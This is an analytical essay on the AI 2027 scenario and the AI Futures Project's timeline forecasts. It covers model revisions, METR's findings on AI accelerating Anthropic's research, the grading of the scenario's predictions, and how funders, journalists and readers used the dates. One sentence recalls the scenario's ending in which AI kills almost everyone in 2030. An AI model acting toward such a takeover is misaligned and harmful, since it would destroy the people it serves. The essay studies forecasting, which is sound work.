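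Growth in compute makes takeoff faster than these numbers alone imply. With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 43% chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) within three years. He raised this to 60% in his overall forecast, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

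### Where the five years came from

With Lifland's median inputs, the April 2025 model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grow superexponentially and in September 2028 if they grow exponentially. The new model predicts one in December 2031. The authors divide the difference between January 2027 and December 2031 into four parts.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Revised inputs, mostly about the growth of time horizons | About 1 year |
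| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Including the limited compute for experiments | About 1 year |

The authors write that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. The only part of the shift they tie to a new observation is 0.6 years within the first row, which they added because 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland had assumed. That adjustment did not account for a strong result for Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% reliability.

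The five years also overlap with the earlier corrections, so the two shifts can't be added. The two-year item combines diminishing returns, which Lifland had already included because of Johnson's criticism, with a lower estimate of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. The code error accounts for half of that reduction. Outside critics therefore contributed to most of the largest item on the list.

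On 8 January 2026, the authors fixed a problem in their comparison of the two models. The fix moved the new model's superhuman coder dates slightly later and made its takeoffs slightly slower.

The assumed shape of time-horizon growth still affected Kokotajlo's forecast about as much as the four changes in the table combined. His settings put the automated coder in 2029. When he made time horizons grow exponentially and changed nothing else, the date moved to 2034. Also setting the doubling time to the roughly four months seen in recent models brought it back to 2030.

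Lifland again put his overall median later than the model's, citing unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive before mid-2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after 2085.

### The reversal of April 2026

In December, Kokotajlo said he would move his forecast dates earlier if benchmark trends kept up their pace or if AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026. He thought it more likely than not that progress would slow within a year or two.

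The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's overall median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The starting medians, late 2029 and early 2032, are a few months earlier than those in December's post. The authors had switched to METR's updated tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their estimate of the current doubling time fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he required of an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

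A rough calculation separates the effects of Kokotajlo's two changes, assuming that the best 80% horizon at the time was about 2.5 hours, a working year has 2,000 hours, and the doubling time stays constant.

| Required horizon | Doubling time | Months to go |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 62 |
| 3 years | 4 months | 45 |
| 1 year | 4 months | 39 |

The faster doubling time moves the forecast 17 months earlier, and the lower requirement moves it another six. Kokotajlo's forecast actually moved by about 18 months, less than this 23-month total, partly because later doublings go faster in his model and so matter less.

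The larger of the two changes had fairly good support because several new models had continued the fast trend. The smaller one was based on an impression of a single model, whose abilities METR could barely measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6. The top of that interval is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the faster pace.

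Practical use of AI was also evidence for earlier dates. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies also kept predicting that research would be automated sooner than the authors expected. The authors gave these predictions only a little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

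### Forecasting from coding uplift

By August the authors had lost some confidence in using time horizons to predict when the automated coder would arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Forecasters also disagree about how superexponential the trend is, which leads to very different dates. The authors therefore added two more ways to set the requirement for an automated coder, and gave the most weight to coding uplift.

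An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the quantity they extend is uplift minus one, the part that AI contributes. If it doubles at a constant rate, then

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift required − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current uplift of 2x, a required uplift of 20x and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a forecast of May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

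| Input changed | Months to go | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2x | 33 | May 2029 |
| Current uplift of 1.04x | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32x required | 25 | September 2028 |

The requirement matters much less here than for time horizons. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the full model's median, adds less than four months. The present level matters more, although researchers could in principle measure it. The 4x comes from an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff. The two low values come from METR's second developer trial, which METR thought understated the benefit of AI. Kokotajlo's 2x is a judgement between the survey and trial figures.

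The evidence for the doubling time is even weaker. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. That would mean a doubling time of about two months, which the authors lengthened to 3.5 because the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend. They accept that employees may exaggerate, but reason that steady exaggeration wouldn't create growth. That argument is only partly reassuring because the surveys differed. The first figure is a median among some of the heaviest users of Claude Code, and the second is a geometric mean. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt.

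A reader of the update raised a deeper objection, that no speedup of human coders, however large, shows that AI can work without them. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding almost instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed. The uplift is then about 20x, which meets Kokotajlo's requirement, but a company that dismissed its engineers couldn't finish its projects because no one would do the remaining 5%.

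The full model avoids this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%, so AI eventually learns every task. The authors consider a ceiling of exactly 100% unrealistic, since some tasks would then always need people. They are probably right about the long run, but the date of the automated coder depends on how long the last few tasks take, and the uplift of today's coders is weak evidence of that.

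### Forecasting from revenue

The third method relates the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer to AI ability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the authors estimate that the index is now rising 15 points a year, so the past relationship implies that revenue will grow tenfold every year. They then guess how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder.

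Tying revenue to ability instead of the calendar lets the forecast respond if data centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. The forecast still leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as a company using more of its compute to serve customers or raising its margins. The authors allowed for these by entering growth of five to seven times a year instead of ten. A hundredfold increase takes about 2.6 years at six times a year, compared with two years at ten times.

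The December post had included a cruder extrapolation from the revenue of leading AI companies, which was then about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, it would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. The authors noted that every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

### Whether three methods are three pieces of evidence

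With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date for the automated coder. He had guessed the inputs without working out the results, so he found the agreement striking and became slightly more confident. In a footnote to the August update, the AI Futures Project concedes that the authors may have subconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at results while choosing, but Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs.

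The agreement among the three methods deserves less weight than Kokotajlo gave it. The methods only set the requirement for an automated coder. After that, they use the same equations for research and the same forecasts of compute and staff, so an error in those would move all three dates together. Much of the data on uplift and revenue also comes from one company, Anthropic.

Each method also depends on a guess about the threshold AI must reach, made by someone who already has a rough date in mind. The spread between forecasters suggests that these guesses affect the results. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland had the same three methods and data, but their overall medians in August ranged from November 2027 to January 2030. Some of that gap comes from adjustments outside the model, but methods that constrained the date tightly would have left less room for disagreement. A better test would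 have people with no published forecast choose each method's inputs separately, before anyone ran the model.

Some other changes in August affected takeoff but had little effect on the date of the automated coder. The model now includes the time it takes to train a new AI after each improvement in methods, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. But Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which makes fast takeoffs more likely. He did so because of an evaluation by P-Zero Research that was unpublished at the time.

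### Grading the scenario

The authors also compare actual events with the ones in *AI 2027*. For each measurable prediction they estimate a pace: 100% means that reality is keeping up with the scenario, and 50% means it is moving half as fast. They then stretch the scenario's remaining dates to match:

new date = 2025.25 + (scenario date − 2025.25) ÷ pace

Here 2025.25 is the time of publication, and the authors use the start of 2027 as the scenario's date for the automated coder.

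| Pace | Date of the automated coder |
|---|---|
| 60% | Early 2028 |
| 65% | End of 2027 |
| 75% | Mid-2027 |
| 90% | Early 2027 |

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) first put the pace at about 65%, averaging the predictions within each category before combining the categories. The mean of the individual predictions was 75% and the median 84%, but they considered those worse indicators. They raised the figure to about 75% in July and gave a range of 70–90% in August. By then they had dropped some older predictions, along with one about a Chinese company's compute for which they had too little data.

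AI 2027's biggest miss was its forecast of public attention to AI. The survey its authors chose to measure attention showed no increase, though they suspect the survey was a poor choice. Public attention arguably doesn't belong in a measure of technical progress, since AI improves at the same speed whether or not the public notices.

The scenario also had China's government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing compute acquisition in mid-2026. The authors think they would have heard if this had happened. The scenario's leading American company had by then secured itself against criminal hacking groups and disgruntled insiders, but the authors judge that Anthropic and OpenAI have not. The scenario was more accurate about how far Chinese models lag behind the best American ones. It put the gap at about six months, and a comparison on the Epoch Capabilities Index puts it at about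 seven.

In the February grading, AI's speed-up of AI research had reached only 17% of the predicted level, and one critic complained that benchmark scores and data centre construction were raising the average. The authors reply that part of the shortfall comes from lowering their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start. But the speed-up drives everything after 2026 in the scenario, so progress at 75% of the predicted pace elsewhere was weak evidence that later events would also unfold at 75% of the predicted pace.

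Even so, *AI 2027* compares well with other forecasts from the same period. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Those who had been too optimistic were mostly leaders of AI companies, and only slightly so. By its authors' grading, *AI 2027* was also too optimistic.

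### The forecast of November 2026

In August, Kokotajlo's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about the end of 2028. Less than three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all its authors expected one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

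Their main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the update. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining on a combined index of tests 1.9 times as fast as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors turn this into a speed-up from AI alone:

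1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Speeding up all AI progress by a factor of 1.7 implies a much larger effect on researchers' work, because compute also limits progress. In the April 2025 model's formula, where algorithms contribute half of progress, AI would have to make work on algorithms 2.4 times as fast. The authors calculate that this speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, the same general quantity had been the furthest behind the scenario. Some of that reversal must be due to poor measurement.

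Under the August model, this was very unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive, the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November was less than 4%. The agreement among the three methods didn't guard against this error, because they all shared the part of the model that was wrong.

The authors responded with several new estimates for the superhuman AI researcher.

| Method | Date |
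|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report in their own work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, if software alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
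| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The earliest date is the least trustworthy. The authors ran their model with its existing inputs and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate. With Kokotajlo's inputs, fewer than one run in 25 remained, and those runs combined unusually aggressive values for several inputs. If the model failed because it omitted something, these runs match the present for the wrong reason, and their 2027 dates mean little. The forecast moves later if the runs must also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The authors reached no firm conclusion about why the model failed, and they warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes.

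The simpler extrapolations don't depend on those selected runs, and most still give 2027. But nearly all use data from Anthropic. They also depend on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, and the public cannot fully check the evidence behind that guess. METR judged that faster growth in training compute couldn't explain the change, but the published report omits the specific evidence. If the overall acceleration were a factor of 1.3, the low end of what METR would find unsurprising, the same 80% share would give an AI speed-up of only 1.24.

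In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later doubted the conclusions the forecasters drew from them. He thinks compute for experiments, rather than training, is a likely cause of the acceleration. If so, AI's share of the acceleration would be smaller. At 40% instead of 80%, for example, AI would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.4. The December 2025 model already treats experiment compute as a separate input, so the authors could test this explanation if Anthropic released the figures.

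His other objection is about the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. The AI Futures Model treats this step as one more milestone of AI research. People who expect superintelligence much later usually dispute this step, arguing that AI will lack data from fields outside AI research. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds. His objection is sound, and it matters more for the 35–65% forecast than for the date of the superhuman AI researcher.

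Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks much of the change was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster internal pace for months. The AI 2027 authors had reason to discount those claims because the companies had an interest in making them, but METR's report has now partly supported the claims. The model's selected runs can soon be tested, because February 2027 is less than three months away.

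## How funders, journalists and readers used the forecasts

People acted on these forecasts long before anyone could check them. Open Philanthropy funded AI safety work while its staff estimated when AGI would arrive, newspapers reported the dates in *AI 2027*, and some readers changed careers. Most of the evidence for this comes from the people involved, so it is weaker than the evidence about the models.

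### Whether long timelines steered Open Philanthropy's grants

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky asked insiders to rebut a charge he had been making in private. He believed that Open Philanthropy had expected AGI in about 30 years and put the risk of AI ruining humanity's future below 10%, and that these beliefs had determined its grants. He recalled staff telling him that his own institute's chances of funding would depend on the views represented by Cotra's report and by Joe Carlsmith's, which put the risk at about 5%. He wanted to know whether anyone who expected AGI sooner, or thought it more dangerous, had controlled substantial money before ChatGPT came out in late 2022; he did not consider it enough that staff were free to disagree.

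Rohin Shah, who had worked at a research centre that Open Philanthropy funded, agreed that 30 years and 10% fairly summarised Open Philanthropy's views in 2020. But he thought these figures made little difference to its grants for technical research, because funders can do more good in cases where AGI comes early.

A funder could expect AGI in 2050 and still choose most of its grants with the 2030s in mind. Suppose a grant does ten times as much good if AGI arrives by 2036 as it does if AGI arrives later. Even at the 15% chance Cotra gave to AGI by 2036, that scenario would account for about 64% of the grant's expected benefit (0.15 × 10 against 0.85 × 1).

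Karnofsky, who oversaw the AI grants, replied that this is roughly what he did. Between 2016 and 2022 he spent a lot of time considering what Open Philanthropy should do if AGI were ten, five or three years away. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, also thought most of the AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous AGI than Yudkowsky's figures imply. He pointed to a 2016 article in which Karnofsky wrote that he prioritized AI so highly partly because he thought there was more than a 10% chance of AGI within 20 years. That article is the best evidence in the exchange because Karnofsky wrote it nine years before the criticism.

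The replies are convincing about which AI projects Open Philanthropy chose, but less so about how much it spent on AI. On the assumptions above, the same grant is worth 2.3 times as much to a funder who gives 2036 a 50% chance as to one who gives it 15%, so a late median could have reduced its total spending. Karnofsky answered that spending faster would have been a mistake. People with the shortest timelines had urged him to maximise spending and do less on policy, and he still thinks both would have made things worse. Nobody in the discussion reviewed the grants year by year, which would have tested the criticism better than relying on memory.

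Yudkowsky also accused Open Philanthropy of promoting its long timelines. He didn't think it helped to also publicise a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. He compared this to an expert in an expensive suit on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance of serious flooding within a week while someone else is trying to get the passengers into lifeboats. He suspected that researchers learned what their funder believed and wrote accordingly.

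Shah, by contrast, remembered an Open Philanthropy employee once refusing to tell him their view on a question, to keep grantees from adopting it. But he granted that some communities had deferred heavily to Open Philanthropy, mostly because of its reputation for careful thinking. This supports Yudkowsky's argument, because it means a published median could spread without anyone trying to promote it.

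People close to Open Philanthropy may also have held private views that differed from their public statements. One commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which two people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously. They wouldn't say so openly because they feared attracting people to AI who would see its importance but not its dangers.

Davidson's takeoff report, which gave earlier dates, came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on it said that the basic model existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021 and the report was essentially finished before ChatGPT's release. A year of review and checking explains the delay well enough, without supposing that Open Philanthropy held the report back until such views were respectable.

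### The audience for *AI 2027*

Far more people read *AI 2027* than any earlier forecaster could have expected to reach. Within weeks, by the team's own count, almost a million people had visited its website and 166,000 had watched an interview with its authors (quoted in titotal, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, 2025). A YouTube video about it later drew millions of views. In a 2026 interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland puts this response at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

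He thinks many readers correctly concluded that AGI could come soon, but that the title led some to focus on 2027 itself. The team kept the story's dates after Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028, because shifting everything by a year would have taken a lot of work. The timelines model had not produced those dates either. Lifland told AXRP that the team took its computing figures more or less directly from a forecast, while the timelines and takeoff models mainly explained the team's reasoning. The story came with five research appendices and a set of simulations, so a visitor could easily have assumed that the models had generated its dates.

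Yudkowsky disliked the title too, because he expected it to damage the authors' credibility once 2027 came. He hadn't told them because he thought it would make no difference. Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained. Kokotajlo's top two choices in the team's survey also contained the year, and in hindsight he thinks only his third, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been an improvement.

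The authors had also hoped that critics would publish rival scenarios, and Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared. AI Futures Project praised titotal for writing one, though titotal says it isn't a forecast.

### The news reports of January 2026

When the authors released their new model in December 2025, news coverage presented its later dates as a doomsayer changing his mind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) called him a leading doomsayer who was rethinking "the Timeline for Humanity's End".

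The authors replied that month in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. They named articles in the Guardian, the Independent, Inc. and the Daily Mirror, and found three recurring mistakes:

- Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of 2027.
- Several compared the old most likely year with a new median.
- Several took the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, when the site was showing results for Lifland's inputs.

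Inc. also wrongly claimed in its headline that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of humanity in 2027. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027, and in one of the two endings AI kills almost everyone in 2030.

The forecasters listed their past median forecasts for when AGI would arrive, to show what they had actually believed. They define AGI as AI that is better than the top human experts at practically every cognitive task.

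| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The earliest entries are rough. Kokotajlo's first two are guesses based on the probabilities he had entered on Metaculus for 2040, and his figure for November 2020 referred to a "point of no return" rather than AGI.

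The mistakes could greatly exaggerate how much the forecasts had changed. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Lifland's own median for AGI was a year and a half earlier than his model's, which was therefore around mid-2036. Someone who compared that date with the scenario's 2027 and attributed both to Kokotajlo would report a delay of about nine years, almost four times the actual change in his median.

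The reporters were right that the forecasts had moved later, though, and the authors admit that they hadn't displayed their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. Headlines about a retreat were out of date three months later, when the medians moved earlier again. AI Futures Project subtitled that update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!"

### Acting on a model with known faults

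Titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models", and reported seeing this happen with *AI 2027*. As a physicist, titotal wanted a model to have strong theoretical support or a record of matching data before anyone acted on it, and found neither in *AI 2027*. Titotal advised people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and avoid any that would go badly if the forecast were wrong.

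Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that people who reject the model still have to guess, and that intuition with a model is better than intuition alone. Lifland's example is whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Someone who enrols because AGI seems too speculative to consider has in effect assumed that it is far away, while someone who avoids all such commitments has assumed that it might be near. Lifland also finds "extreme uncertainty" too vague to act on, because it could mean an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years or some weight on the short timelines common at AI companies.

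The model's faults could change the decision in his example. Suppose law school costs $350,000 in fees and lost earnings, and adds $600,000 to later income unless AGI makes the degree worthless. Enrolling then pays if the chance of a worthless degree is below about 42%. Corrections to the time horizon model lowered its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to 30%. A student who crudely treated those estimates as the chance of a worthless degree would have decided against law school in April 2025 but enrolled after the corrections.

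Gregory Lewis, commenting below titotal's critique, suggested limiting the effect of the *AI 2027* model's errors by giving it very little weight and consulting a wide range of other models, including some in which progress stalls. If the other models average 15% and the *AI 2027* model gets a tenth of the weight, the combined chance is 19% before the corrections and 16.5% after them, so the student enrols either way. This seems the best answer anyone gave, although someone still has to choose the models and the weights.

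Another commenter, Ben West, asked which models titotal would prefer people to use. JWS, a forum member, objected that a formal model can be worse than none. JWS's examples included the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity in Europe before critics found a spreadsheet error in it. West explained that he counted intuition as a kind of model and meant only that it deserved no special trust.

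JWS's examples are good reasons not to trust a model just because it is formal, but weaker reasons not to publish one. Critics found the spreadsheet error only because they could redo the calculation. *AI 2027* was released with its code, and titotal published a list of its faults less than three months later.

Some readers who accepted titotal's technical points still thought the advice was one-sided, because doing nothing is also risky. People had linked several decisions to short timelines, including moving into AI safety work, saving more, and putting off a PhD, a house or children. Most of these do limited harm if AGI comes late, though some people who delay having children will be unable to have them later. Policy work may offer no safe middle course, because a campaign that has to succeed within five years differs greatly from a career that builds towards influence in thirty.

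Lifland mostly agreed that people shouldn't do things that would backfire if AGI took a long time. The remaining dispute was over how much the model should change the minds of people who had doubted that AGI could come soon. A commenter called Arepo sensibly argued that the scenario was a defensible reason not to dismiss early AGI, but not to shift a large share of charitable spending towards preparing for 2027.

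### Changes in how the authors report forecasts

The authors accepted many complaints about how they had presented the model, but they never agreed that they should have withheld it.

| What misled readers | What the authors did about it |
|---|---|
| A published graph showed a curve from a simpler formula than the model's | They issued a new version that adds real model runs, and said they had edited it |
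| The write-up didn't plainly say how much was judgement | They added a notice that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" |
| Readers confused most likely years, medians and model results | They listed each separately, with their overall forecasts apart from the model's results |
| Journalists took Lifland's dates for Kokotajlo's | They made Kokotajlo's inputs the default on the website |
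| Lifland revised the model in May 2025 without announcing it | He apologised, and the team began publishing regular updates in 2026 |
| Forecasts didn't say whether they allowed for a deliberate slowdown | Since August 2026 they have assumed that there won't be one |

The last change matters most to anyone who later scores the forecasts. If a government halts AI development in 2027, a forecast that assumed no slowdown hasn't failed, but one that allowed for government action may have. Changing the website's default is a smaller fix that makes the journalists' assumption correct, but people who quote the site still need to say whose inputs they are using.

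Paying critics to find errors can uncover significant mistakes for little money. Titotal and Peter Johnson, whose criticism led to most of the corrections to the time horizon model, received a total of $1,000. However, they were paid after publication, when most of the forecast's audience had already seen the original dates.

When a reader asked about the new model in January 2026, titotal wasn't keen to go through it all again, but still hoped the authors would test it against actual data, which better labelling can't replace. The authors had said in June 2025 that they would like more such tests, but couldn't yet test every part of a model that included all the factors they thought important.
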